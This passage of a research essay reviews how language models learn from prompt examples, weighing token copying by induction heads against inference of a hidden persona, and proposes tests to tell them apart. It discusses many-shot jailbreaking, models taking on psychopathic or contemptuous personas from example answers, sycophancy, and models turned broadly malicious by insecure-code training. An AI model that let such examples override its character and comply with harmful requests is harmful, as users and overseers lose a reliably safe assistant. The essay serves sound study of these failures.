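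The start token smooths the prediction in a different way. Its score doesn't depend on the current context, so it adds a constant amount, which this construction spreads evenly over the vocabulary. If the start token counts as much as A exact matches and partial matches count for almost nothing, the result is the pseudo-count formula with a prior guess of 1 ÷ V for every word. The last row of the table uses A = 1 and a vocabulary of 20. In a full language model, other components would have to supply the more informative prior that the copying baseline uses.

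Partial matching can also limit how much a model learns from repetition. When A is fixed, enough examples will bring a copied word's probability arbitrarily close to 100%. In this circuit, however, each additional "not a bright idea" adds a weight of 100 for "bright" and a weight of 1 for each of the other three words. The probability of "bright" therefore can't exceed 100 ÷ 103, or 97%, and its NLL levels off at 0.03 nats. So a learning curve can flatten even when the model is counting and every example in the prompt follows the pattern, although a model can avoid this ceiling by raising β as the prompt grows.

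To test whether transformers learn these solutions, the researchers trained them on sequences of five symbols in which each symbol depended on the previous two. In one version of the task, each pair of symbols had its own unrelated probabilities for the next symbol, so add-one smoothing was the best possible method. Raw counting did badly on short sequences. The trained transformers came close to the optimum, using the start token as a pseudo-count when there was one and giving weight to partial matches when there wasn't.

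In the other version, contexts that ended in the same symbol had related probabilities, so shorter contexts were informative. The trained models clearly beat add-constant smoothing at every constant tested. A hand-built circuit with only β₁ and β₂ trainable did as well as fully trainable transformers, including one of standard design. The trained models also had the predicted attention patterns, with more weight on matches in the latest symbol than in the older one.

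Add-constant smoothing is a weak baseline when shorter contexts help, and the comparison did not include Kneser–Ney, the strongest classical method. The experiments show that induction heads can learn to smooth, but not how they compare with the best counting methods. They also used two-layer models and only five symbols, and the researchers leave deeper models and natural text to future work.

### Two sources of counts in natural text

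Natural text is harder to interpret because a model can use statistics from its training data as well as from the prompt. Given only "N", GPT-2 already favours common continuations it learned in training, such as "athan" and "ancy". If "Nathan" appears earlier in the prompt, "athan" becomes more likely. Only this increase is in-context copying, but training alone can lead to the same word. If a model completes "what a stupid" with "question", the phrase may come from the prompt or may just be common in English.

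Counts from a large corpus can predict many tokens by themselves. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built an n-gram model with no upper limit on n. The model finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the current text that also occurs in the corpus, then predicts whatever followed that run there. With a corpus of 360 billion tokens, it correctly predicted 47% of the tokens in new human-written documents, compared with 29% for a model limited to five-token runs. When the match was at least 15 tokens long, it was right more than 75% of the time. The researchers had removed corpus documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents, so that the model could not succeed by copying from the same text.

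Nguyen found that n-gram rules, also based on corpus counts, agreed with a language model 79% of the time. Each rule keeps, ignores or treats as a wildcard each of the last seven tokens. The 79% figure overstates how well counting matches the model, because for every token Nguyen chose the closest of 378 rules after seeing the model's prediction. A single rule fixed in advance, which backed off to the longest run of preceding tokens found in the corpus, agreed with the model only 57% of the time. Nguyen calls the results descriptions rather than explanations because they do not predict which rule will fit. The study does not cover in-context learning.

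Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, found that about 60% of tokens in a popular training corpus of web text had occurred earlier in the same 4,000-token context. They added an explicit copying component to language models. As with the speech-recognition cache of 1991, the final prediction is a weighted average, but the model sets the weight separately for each token and learns which earlier positions to copy from. At sizes from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, models with this component predicted text better than ordinary ones. They also relied on fewer induction heads, which suggests that the component had taken over part of those heads' work. The models used the component more as documents grew longer.

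The size of the improvement doesn't measure how much language models copy, because predictions improved even for tokens where the copying component was almost inactive. Godey and Artzi attribute most of the benefit to the training signal flowing better through the network. Like the neural cache of 2016, the component chooses positions by comparing internal vectors, so it shows what a model copies but not why.

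### Heads that suppress copying

Copying can lead to errors such as predicting "Dursley" after every "Mrs", and models learn to counteract it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one attention head in the smallest GPT-2 model. Given "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict "love" again. In response, the head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's probability, which makes "war" more likely.

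To measure how much of the head's behavior this explains, the researchers removed everything the head did except lower the probability of words that appeared in the context and that the model was already predicting strongly. The remaining behavior reproduced 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions for a large collection of web text.

The copying in a model's output can therefore be weaker than what its induction heads produce. A baseline that always follows the counts will overestimate copying wherever suppression is active, which is one way copying's estimated share of an effect can exceed 100%. McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when the suppression head acts or how strongly, so their account can't be used to correct the baseline.

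Suppression also complicates experiments that disable copying. In one test, GPT-2 reads that John and Mary went to a store and that Mary gave a bottle of milk to somebody, and must supply "John". Three heads normally copy the name. When the researchers removed them, the suppressing heads had less copying to counteract and so had a weaker effect, which restored part of the lost performance. This accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. If a behaviour survives the removal of copying heads, this kind of adjustment in the rest of the model may account for some of what survives.

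## How much in-context learning remains when copying is removed?

Researchers have removed copying either by training models that get little reward for it or by disabling the attention heads responsible in models that already copy. Both kinds of model can still learn many simple tasks from examples. Nobody seems to have checked whether they can still adopt a persona.

These experiments depend on a distinction between extractive and abstractive tasks. In an extractive task, the answer is in the prompt. After "foil car purple: foil", for example, a model has to complete "pen cloud window:" with "pen". In an abstractive task, the answer has to come from what the model learned in training. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model has to recall "Cairo", and the examples only indicate that it should name a capital.

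### Training without a reward for repetition

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, by Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, describes a training method called HAPAX that ignores tokens that complete a repeated pair. This excluded 31.7% of the training text. The researchers compared the resulting one-billion-parameter model with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text.

The copying test gave each model a string of random tokens followed by the start of the same string, and checked whether the model could continue it. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, in relative terms. Having fewer tokens to learn from doesn't explain this gap. About a quarter of the way through training, a control model whose training ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, repeated 93.5% of strings correctly, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary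 model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

The researchers then tested the finished models on 34 abstractive tasks, with five examples in each prompt. The HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. In a second version of the test, where none of the five examples had the same answer as the final question, the HAPAX model scored higher, at 22.1% to the ordinary model's 15.1%.

| Average accuracy | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
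|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Spelling and capitals (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying sentences (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |

The second test leaves the correct answer out of the examples, which makes it possible to detect copying that the standard test misses. A task that is abstractive in principle can still have so few possible answers that the right one usually appears among the examples. For instance, the task of naming the instrument a musician plays has only four possible answers. The ordinary model got 24% of these right in the standard test and almost none when the examples left out the correct instrument. Across all 34 tasks, it lost more than a quarter of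 its accuracy, and over half of that loss came from the three sentence-classification tasks.

But keeping the correct answer out of the prompt also makes copying harmful. If a review is positive and the prompt can't contain the label "positive", all five examples must be labelled "negative", and a model that copies the most common label will get every such question wrong. The ordinary model scored 2.7% on this task, far below chance. It may have copied the examples' label even when it could recognise that a review was positive.

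The HAPAX model has the opposite bias. Its training only counts a prediction when the pair of tokens is new, so the token that followed an earlier match is never the right answer. This discourages the model from repeating labels. In a larger pair of models (2.8 billion parameters), HAPAX scored 29% on the standard sentiment test and 87% when the examples left out the right label. A model could achieve much of that improvement just by choosing a label that wasn't in the examples. The gap between 22.1% and 15.1% therefore probably exaggerates how much better HAPAX is at working out a task.

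Tasks whose answers rarely recur give a fairer comparison. Keeping the answer out of the prompt made almost no difference to translation, or to tasks such as putting a verb in the past tense. HAPAX did better on both kinds of task despite being much worse at copying, which is good evidence that a model can learn some abstractive tasks without first becoming a strong copier. The evidence is weaker for harder tasks, since neither model translated more than about 6% of words correctly.

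HAPAX did not remove copying completely either. A stricter version also ignored repeated pairs of similar tokens, which excluded 52.5% of the training text and cut accuracy on random strings by 89%. Its average on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer kept out. Copying may have been more useful than the milder version's results suggested, but the stricter model also had less than half the usual text to learn from. It still translated better than the ordinary model.

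More direct attempts to prevent copying failed. When Şahin and colleagues penalised the attention pattern typical of induction heads, the model learned to fetch the same information from a neighbouring position. When they kept resetting the weights of any head that developed the pattern, a smaller model ended up with three times as many such heads as usual. Training can evidently recreate copying in other ways, so a model without recognisable induction heads may still copy.

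Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much a model's predictions improve between the 50th and 500th tokens. This score got worse as the HAPAX model trained, even while the model learned abstractive tasks. When calculated only on tokens that copying couldn't predict, the scores of the HAPAX model and the ordinarily trained model were statistically indistinguishable. The sudden jump in the score during ordinary training therefore mostly reflects models learning to copy.

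HAPAX shows what a model can learn under unusual training, but an ordinary model may do the same tasks differently. Disabling two of the ordinary model's previous-token heads, which perform the first step of the induction circuit, brought its few-shot accuracy close to zero. The HAPAX model was less sensitive to losing such heads.

### Heads that carry the task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads carry a summary of the task that the examples demonstrate. To find these heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then shuffled the answers in new prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. If this made the correct answer more likely, that head carried useful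 information about the task.

Adding together the average outputs of the most influential heads gives a function vector. Todd and colleagues inserted these vectors into models given no examples, so the prompt contained no answers to copy. On six tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, from 5.5% to 57.5%. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The test used only questions that each model could answer when given ten examples. A function vector often contains information about which words are suitable answers, but the researchers found that this information alone wasn't enough to reconstruct the vector.

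Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled 1% to 20% of the heads in each model by replacing each head's output with its average, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. They identified the function-vector heads using separate tasks.

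Disabling induction heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads did, but less than disabling function-vector heads. Heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other, so some of the disabled induction heads may also have been working as function-vector heads. A second test left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, even with the top induction heads intact.

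The difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on accuracy, which may be why early work on small models gave induction heads such a large role. The results depend even more on the choice of measure. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads had more influence than function-vector heads on how much predictions improved between the 50th and 500th tokens, although this difference shrank with size. A model can therefore rely on copying to continue a long document but use it very little when following ten examples of a task.

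Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, reached a different conclusion using models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. Disabling a small number of induction heads reduced performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, bringing it close to random guessing. On language tasks, it removed most of the benefit of having examples. Yin and Steinhardt attribute results like this partly to heads that serve both functions. That is plausible, since the effect of disabling induction heads in their own experiments largely disappeared when they left those shared heads intact. But this also preserves any copying the shared heads do, so the test covers only heads that specialise in copying.

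The balance also depends on how developers build a model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) studied models that start with few layers and gain duplicates of them during training, and models that run the same layers more than once. At sizes up to 3 billion parameters, both types relied more than a standard model on induction heads to learn from examples. Function-vector heads remained important in all of them.

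Induction heads and function-vector heads may have a common origin. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads early in training, while no head changed in the other direction. They suggest that learning to copy may help a model learn to represent tasks. In HAPAX, a partial test of this idea, the model still developed function-vector heads and abstractive tasks still depended on them, so these heads can apparently form without the usual surge of copying first.

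### Copying a meaning instead of a word

So far, "copying" has meant repeating tokens, but models can also copy a meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified a separate set of heads, called concept induction heads, that copy whole words or names. For example, a model may split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". A normal induction head promotes only the next token, but some heads also make "ax" more likely before the model has produced the "w", which suggests that they are copying the whole word.

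The researchers disabled each set of heads while models worked through lists of words. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, this had quite different effects:

| Task | Token-copying heads disabled | Concept-copying heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Repeating English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translating, or giving synonyms and antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |

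Two other models gave similar results, but the effect of removing token-copying heads was less clear in a fourth. The middle row is an example of redundancy because either set of heads alone can repeat an English word.

With 32 token-copying heads disabled, the models paraphrased text they were asked to copy. When Llama 2 was asked to repeat a sentence that began "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", it wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest. Another model was asked to copy a short Python loop and rewrote it as an equivalent single line.

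Concept heads and function-vector heads also contribute different information. In translation experiments by Feucht and colleagues, concept heads supplied the meaning of the answer, and function-vector heads supplied the operation to perform on it. The researchers took the output of concept heads from a prompt translating the Spanish for "child" into Italian and inserted it into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model gave the Chinese for "child". Transplanting the output of function-vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

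A persona test that only checks for shared wording can miss concept copying. For example, if every answer in a prompt calls the user an idiot and the model calls the next user a fool, a token-copying baseline would not predict "fool", but a concept-copying head might. A transfer test therefore has to exclude answers that repeat the content of the examples in other words. If the model advises against sending condolences when nothing in the prompt concerns grief, friendship or colleagues, concept copying is a less likely explanation.

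Models can also continue a pattern when its examples share no words or meanings. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on patterns such as ABA, made from random tokens. Given two examples and the first two tokens of a third, the model completed the third correctly 95% of the time. The answer is in the prompt, but counting tokens wouldn't identify it, because the third example uses new ones. The researchers traced the ability partly to "symbolic induction heads", which predict the next role in the pattern (A or B) while other heads find the matching token.

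Across the model's heads, scores for this ability barely correlated with scores for ordinary induction (r = 0.13) but strongly correlated with function-vector scores (r = 0.82). The heads' outputs still contained traces of the particular tokens, so the roles were not completely abstract. Ordinary induction heads may also depend on inference elsewhere in the model. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these heads learned less from a sequence when researchers disabled other heads that identify which of several hidden contexts applies.

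### What this implies for personas

These results make it unlikely that copying tokens accounts for all in-context learning, but they don't directly apply to personas. HAPAX and the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested were base models. Without post-training, they have no Assistant character for examples to displace and no trained refusals to overcome. Most of the tasks also have one short correct answer. A function vector could plausibly carry a narrow rule such as "answer with an insult", but these experiments don't show whether the same heads could carry a character that also determines what advice to give.

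Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Steering at the Source*. In each of two chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they found three attention heads in a single layer that largely controlled whether answers expressed traits such as malice, flattery or humour. Amplifying a trait's signal in the output of those heads alone made answers express the trait much more strongly. The heads mainly affected style and had little effect on factual content. But the personas came from written instructions, not example answers, so the experiment can't show whether a model given examples copies a character's past answers or infers the character behind them.

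Other studies suggest a less localised mechanism. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced the effect of an assigned persona through layers that add information to the representations of the words naming it, and then through attention layers that use that information. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) found that individual attention heads had only weak effects when a model judged the relevance of documents in an assigned role.

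*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) examined jailbreaks that wrap harmful requests in misleading text. Removing selected attention heads reduced compliance and mostly preserved normal behaviour, but weakening the same heads had small and inconsistent effects. According to the paper, this suggests that the mechanism is spread through the model's internal representations.

None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, disabled induction heads or function-vector heads while a model read hundreds of compliant answers or a persona built from examples. Such an experiment would need to disable token-copying and concept-copying heads separately and together, because either set might compensate for the other. It would also need to leave intact the heads that carry the task, and to score both new insults and answers on unrelated subjects.

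## What does inferring a persona predict that counting does not?

Most of the evidence has to come from models' answers until somebody disables a model's copying heads while it reads persona examples. A model that infers a persona can use one answer as evidence about all the others, which counting can't do when the wording differs.

### Inferring a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave this idea a mathematical form. Documents usually hang together. A short biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that recognises the genre can predict the next word better. Xie and colleagues call the hidden property that unites a document a latent concept. To predict an answer y to a prompt x, the model averages over every concept c that might lie behind the prompt:

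P(y | x) = Σ P(y | c, x) × P(c | x)

By Bayes' rule, the second factor is proportional to P(c) × P(x | c), where P(c) is the concept's prior probability from training and P(x | c) is the probability of the prompt under that concept. Suppose the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". These examples fit a biography, so that concept gets most of the weight and the model answers "Polish", which does not appear in the prompt.

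The concept being inferred can be a character. Suppose a speaker is either contemptuous or polite, and training has put the chance that the speaker is contemptuous at 1%. A contemptuous speaker gives a hostile answer 95% of the time and would advise against sending a colleague condolences 60% of the time. For a polite speaker, the figures are 5% and 2%. Each hostile answer in the prompt then multiplies the odds that the speaker is contemptuous by 95 ÷ 5, or 19.

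| Hostile answers in the prompt | Speaker is contemptuous | Next answer is hostile | Advises against condolences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 6% | 3% |
| 1 | 16% | 19% | 11% |
| 2 | 78% | 76% | 48% |
| 3 | 99% | 94% | 59% |

Counting would also raise the third column. It would leave the fourth alone, because nobody in the prompt has mentioned condolences.

Real prompts make inference harder because they join examples in ways that ordinary text rarely does. Biographies, for instance, rarely jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that inference still favors the right concept as examples accumulate, provided that each example adds more evidence about the concept than the unnatural jump between examples removes. If an average example lowers the odds of a wrong concept against the right one by a factor of e^0.5, ten examples lower them by a factor of e^5,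 or about 148. The proof assumes that training included the right concept.

The experiments used small models and artificial text generated from five concepts, each a random process with hidden states. The models' accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt, up to 64, and with the length of each example. Models learned nothing from the examples if they had been trained on only one concept, or on text that contained every possible transition between tokens but in random order. Models trained on the original five concepts also failed when the prompts came from five concepts that were absent from training.

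That last failure suggests the models weren't counting. Counts build up just as well for an unfamiliar process as for a familiar one, so a counter should have improved at least a little. But the failure doesn't show that language models in general recognise concepts instead of counting. The transformers in Edelman and colleagues' study learned to count when every training sequence came from a new process. Training on a small set of recurring concepts seems to favour recognition, while an endless supply of new ones seems to favour counting, and natural text contains both kinds.

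### The Assistant as a hidden concept

In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, the hidden concept is the Assistant's character. Pre-training supplies the prior, post-training narrows the range of possible Assistants, and the conversation narrows it further. Marks and colleagues interpret many-shot jailbreaking as "overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with all requests".

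Most of the evidence Marks and colleagues cite comes from training, where copying from a prompt is impossible. In one case, a model trained to use archaic bird names also gave the number of US states as 38. The two answers share no wording, but both suggest a nineteenth-century writer. Marks and colleagues also cite work on internal signals for traits such as sycophancy. Training can strengthen these signals, and so can examples of the trait in a prompt. This suggests that prompts and training act partly through the same representations, though a signal could also rise because the model is processing sycophantic text.

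Marks and colleagues are confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but they qualify the theory in ways that make it more plausible and harder to refute. They are less sure that it is the whole explanation, or that it will last as developers spend more on post-training. They warn that the evidence from inside models may be skewed, because features left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones. They also do not claim that the Assistant is a single coherent character in all contexts, or that a model always stays in character.

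A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that, for much of the evidence, their theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious on other subjects, and the theory's explanation is that malicious people write such code. The commenter argued that if the model had stayed harmless elsewhere, the theory's supporters could have said that most insecure code comes from careless but decent programmers. A reply said that the training examples looked too blatant for carelessness. The commenter disagreed, but conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away, and asked for surprising predictions made in advance.

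This objection matters even more for prompts. "Complies with all requests" could equally describe a character or a narrow rule the model has extracted from the examples. Both lead to compliance with the next harmful request. The persona account adds something only if it specifies beforehand what else such an Assistant would do, such as whether it would lie about an unrelated matter.

### Fitting a formula to persona adoption

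In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) used the latent-concept account to make numerical predictions about personas. They asked models, "Is the following statement something you would say?", followed by a statement that a particular persona would either endorse or reject. Each of their five main personas had 1,000 such questions. The personas were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, one that rejected morality, and one that believed life has no meaning.

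Each prompt contained up to 128 of these questions, each followed by the persona's "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's turn. The researchers measured the probability that the model would give the persona's answer to one more question. They used chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from three developers.

They also varied activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state while it runs. To build the vector, they averaged the model's internal states over question-and-answer pairs that matched the persona, then subtracted the average over pairs that didn't. Adding the vector pushes the model towards the persona, and subtracting it pushes the model away.

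With only two hypotheses, the persona and its absence, Bayes' rule is simplest in log-odds. If the persona has probability p, its log-odds are ln[p ÷ (1 − p)], and new evidence is simply added to the starting value. Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change to the prior and examples as evidence. For N examples and steering strength m, their formula is

log-odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−d)

Here b is the starting log-odds, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and d determine how quickly the evidence builds up. The paper assumes that the probability of the persona's answer equals the probability of the persona.

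If every example carried equal evidence, an ideal Bayesian learner would have d = 0 and the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Models learn more slowly, so the researchers discounted the evidence by a power of N to match earlier measurements of in-context learning. The theory of persona inference doesn't predict this slowdown.

The formula does predict when the persona's answer becomes the more likely one, which happens when the log-odds reach zero:

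N\* = [−(a × m + b) ÷ γ]^(1 ÷ (1−d))

Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and d = 0.5, with no steering. The log-odds are then −4 + √N, so the probability of the persona's answer starts at 1.8% and reaches 50% after 16 examples. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds makes them −3 + √N, so the probability reaches 50% after 9 examples instead. A given change in log-odds changes the probability most near 50%, so a small amount of steering can have a large effect there.

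The formula fitted well. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with behaviour held out from the fitting and 0.97 with the observed crossover points. For the other two models, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.97 for behaviour, and 0.91 and 0.97 for crossover points. The correlation for behaviour was also 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, though that model adopted the personas after only a few examples.

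These correlations show that the formula can fill gaps between steering strengths, but not that it can predict a long prompt's effect from short ones. Bigelow and colleagues held out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and fitted the formula to the rest, at every prompt length. Each data point also averages 100 random prompts, and the researchers note that the formula fits averages better than individual responses. A smooth average could hide sudden switches that happen at different points in different prompts.

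The formula also fails under very strong steering, when the models' answers drift towards chance. Steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini, a smaller model.

### Counting the yeses and noes

The design of the questions is stronger evidence against simple copying than the correlations are. In each set, the persona answers "Yes" to half the questions and "No" to the other half. The same words come immediately before every answer, so exact-match counting gives each answer a probability of about 50%, as it did with the blue and green labels. That is an NLL of 0.69 nats, whereas the models approach certainty.

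A random prompt may contain a few more of one answer than the other. That doesn't help on average, because an excess of "Yes" hurts on "No" questions as much as it helps on "Yes" questions.

The copying baseline also includes the model's starting probability, which matters because these models initially assign a high probability to the answer that is wrong for the persona. The table compares the invented example above with a counter that has the same starting probability and a prior worth A = 10 observations, and is given equal numbers of each answer.

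| Examples | Formula, no steering | Formula, steering adds 1 | Balanced counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 15.6% |
| 9 | 26.9% | 50.0% | 24.6% |
| 16 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 31.5% |
| 64 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 43.5% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 46.5% |

For the first nine examples, exact-match counting gives results much like those of the unsteered formula. After that, it approaches 50% but never passes it, so it can't get a model past the crossover. This makes the crossover a useful dividing line.

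This example also shows a flaw in measuring copying by its share of the gain. At 64 examples, the model's NLL has fallen by 4.0 nats and the counter's by 3.2, so copying's share is 80%. But counting can't identify which answer the persona would give. The counter's NLL falls only because a confident wrong answer is replaced with probabilities near 50%. With balanced labels, it is more informative to measure how far a model's NLL falls below 0.69 nats, the NLL of a 50/50 guess.

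Soft matching, which gives more weight to earlier statements that resemble the next one, might do much better. Suppose the next statement is about enjoying power over others, and an earlier statement about liking to control people had the answer "Yes". A soft-matching copier would lean towards "Yes". If statements with the right answer get three times as much total weight as those with the wrong one, the copier gives the right answer a probability of 75%, for a loss of 0.29 nats. To reach 98%, it needs a ratio of 49 to 1. More examples can help, because they make a very close match more likely.

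Bigelow and colleagues did not fit a soft-matching baseline, so their results can't show how well one would perform. A baseline that matched on wording alone would probably make mistakes, because "I would lie to get ahead" and "I would never lie to get ahead" are almost identical but need opposite answers. To separate them reliably, a measure has to detect the attitude each statement expresses without using the character traits that a copying baseline must exclude.

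Balanced labels also don't rule out a narrow rule. The models start out preferring the opposite of what these personas would say, so they could succeed by learning to reverse their usual answers. This is a serious possibility because the same formula also fits a task that involves no character. In another experiment, Bigelow and colleagues gave a model sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" systematically swapped, and the formula predicted the model's behaviour with a correlation of 0.96. A good fit therefore can't show that the model inferred a persona.

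A question that the persona and the Assistant would answer the same way would help to distinguish persona inference from learned answer reversal. A model that has learned to reverse its answers should deny that water is wet, but a model that has inferred a psychopathic persona should not, because psychopathy doesn't change what someone believes about water.

### Why the shape of a learning curve settles little

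Bigelow and colleagues present an S-shaped learning curve, or sigmoid, as a prediction of their theory. Smoothed counting produces one too. If all n examples in a prompt show the same behaviour, which had probability p0 at the start, the pseudo-count formula gives

log-odds = ln[(n + A × p0) ÷ (A × (1 − p0))]

When p0 is small and n is not, this is close to ln n − ln A. The probability is therefore a sigmoid in the logarithm of the number of examples that passes 50% at about n = A. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues can match this curve almost exactly. As d approaches 1, N^(1−d) behaves like a constant plus a small multiple of ln N, and a large γ can compensate for the small multiple.

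A power law does not distinguish the two accounts any better, because a counter's NLL falls roughly as A ÷ n in long prompts. So in an experiment with unbalanced labels, a curve of either shape is compatible with both accounts.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared four such curves: a formula they derived for a learner that chooses between tasks by Bayes' rule, two kinds of power law, and a logistic curve. They fitted each curve to seven chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on tests that included reasoning problems, personality questions and jailbreaks. The average error, relative to the average probability, was 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, and 0.164 and 0.168 for the power laws. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

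Their logistic curve has the form

C ÷ [1 + (n ÷ n₀)^(−s)] + K

For probabilities, setting s = 1, n₀ = A, K = p0 and C = 1 − p0 turns this into (n + A × p0) ÷ (n + A), which is the pseudo-count formula. So a family of curves that includes smoothed counting did at least as well as the formula for task inference. This doesn't show that the models were counting, because the fitted value of s could differ from 1.

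The Bayesian formula had one clear success, in predicting learning curves on artificial text. Arora and colleagues fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and used it to predict the rest. The Bayesian formula had an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the better power law and 0.081 for the logistic curve. But the text came from five hidden processes, as in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, so choosing between a few concepts was the right strategy. Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners, because other formulas fit equally well. They also use their formula to study behaviour that post-training suppresses, which is relevant to choosing defences.

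Steering looks like a better way to distinguish the accounts. Bigelow and colleagues found that it shifts the log-odds by about the same amount regardless of prompt length. If steering changed only p0 in a pseudo-count formula, its effect would shrink as examples accumulated. With p0 = 0.01 and A = 10, steering that adds 1 to the log-odds with no examples in the prompt would add less than 0.04 with ten.

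That seems to favour inference, but the conclusion depends on where steering acts. The researchers built their steering vectors from matching and non-matching answers, and these vectors may raise the log-odds of the persona's answer after the model has processed the examples. The effects of steering and of the examples would then add together even if the examples worked through counting.

### Tests that can tell the explanations apart

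Experiments can better distinguish the two accounts by changing what the prompt implies while keeping the counts fixed, or the reverse. The table gives the simplest prediction of each account.

| Test | Exact-match counting | Soft matching | Narrow rule | Persona inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer: ask about a subject the examples don't touch | No effect | Little effect | No effect | Answers fit the character |
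| Balanced labels: make each answer right equally often | Chance | Depends on the similarity measure | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| Paraphrase: replace the words the answers share | Effect disappears | Effect survives | Effect survives | Effect survives |
| Contrary evidence: explain the answers innocently | No change | Little change | Rule may survive | Effect shrinks |
| Coherence: take the answers from incompatible characters | No change | Little change | Depends on the rule | Effect shrinks |

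Transfer distinguishes persona inference from all three alternatives, so experiments that teach a model a character on one subject and test it on another are especially informative. Researchers have to choose the test questions and write down the predicted answers in advance, because almost any odd answer can be made to fit some character afterwards.

The yes-or-no experiment could easily include a paraphrase test, in which the last question asks for "agree" or "disagree", words the earlier answers never used. A model that only counts tokens would then have nothing to copy, although attention heads that copy meanings might still turn "yes" into "agree". A model that still gave the persona's answers would at least be doing more than repeating tokens.

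If the effect shrinks instead, that doesn't prove copying. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, described personas to models directly, for instance by stating a high or low tolerance for risk, and measured how each of 57 attributes changed the models' choices between two answers. In all six models, the pattern of effects measured under one wording of the prompt predicted choices under another wording less well than a pattern fitted to the new wording. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt often weakened the predictions less. The effect of a stated persona can evidently depend on wording too, so a paraphrase test needs a comparison prompt that names the persona outright and is reworded in the same way.

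If a prompt contains ten hostile answers and ten kind ones, a model that infers whether the speaker is contemptuous or polite returns to its starting probabilities and gives the next answer a 6% chance of being hostile. A counter with the same starting probability and A = 10 would give it a 35% chance. This comparison depends on the available personas, and a model that also includes a moody speaker might predict hostility half the time.

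A cleaner version of this test would add one sentence to the prompt, for example saying that the rude answers are lines from a play. This changes what the answers imply about the speaker without changing any counts among them. Marks and colleagues describe a parallel in training, where teaching a model to write insecure code no longer makes it broadly malicious if the user's message asks for insecure code. In a prompt, the extra sentence might also work as an instruction to be polite, so a fair test would measure politeness separately and look for changes in other traits, such as honesty.

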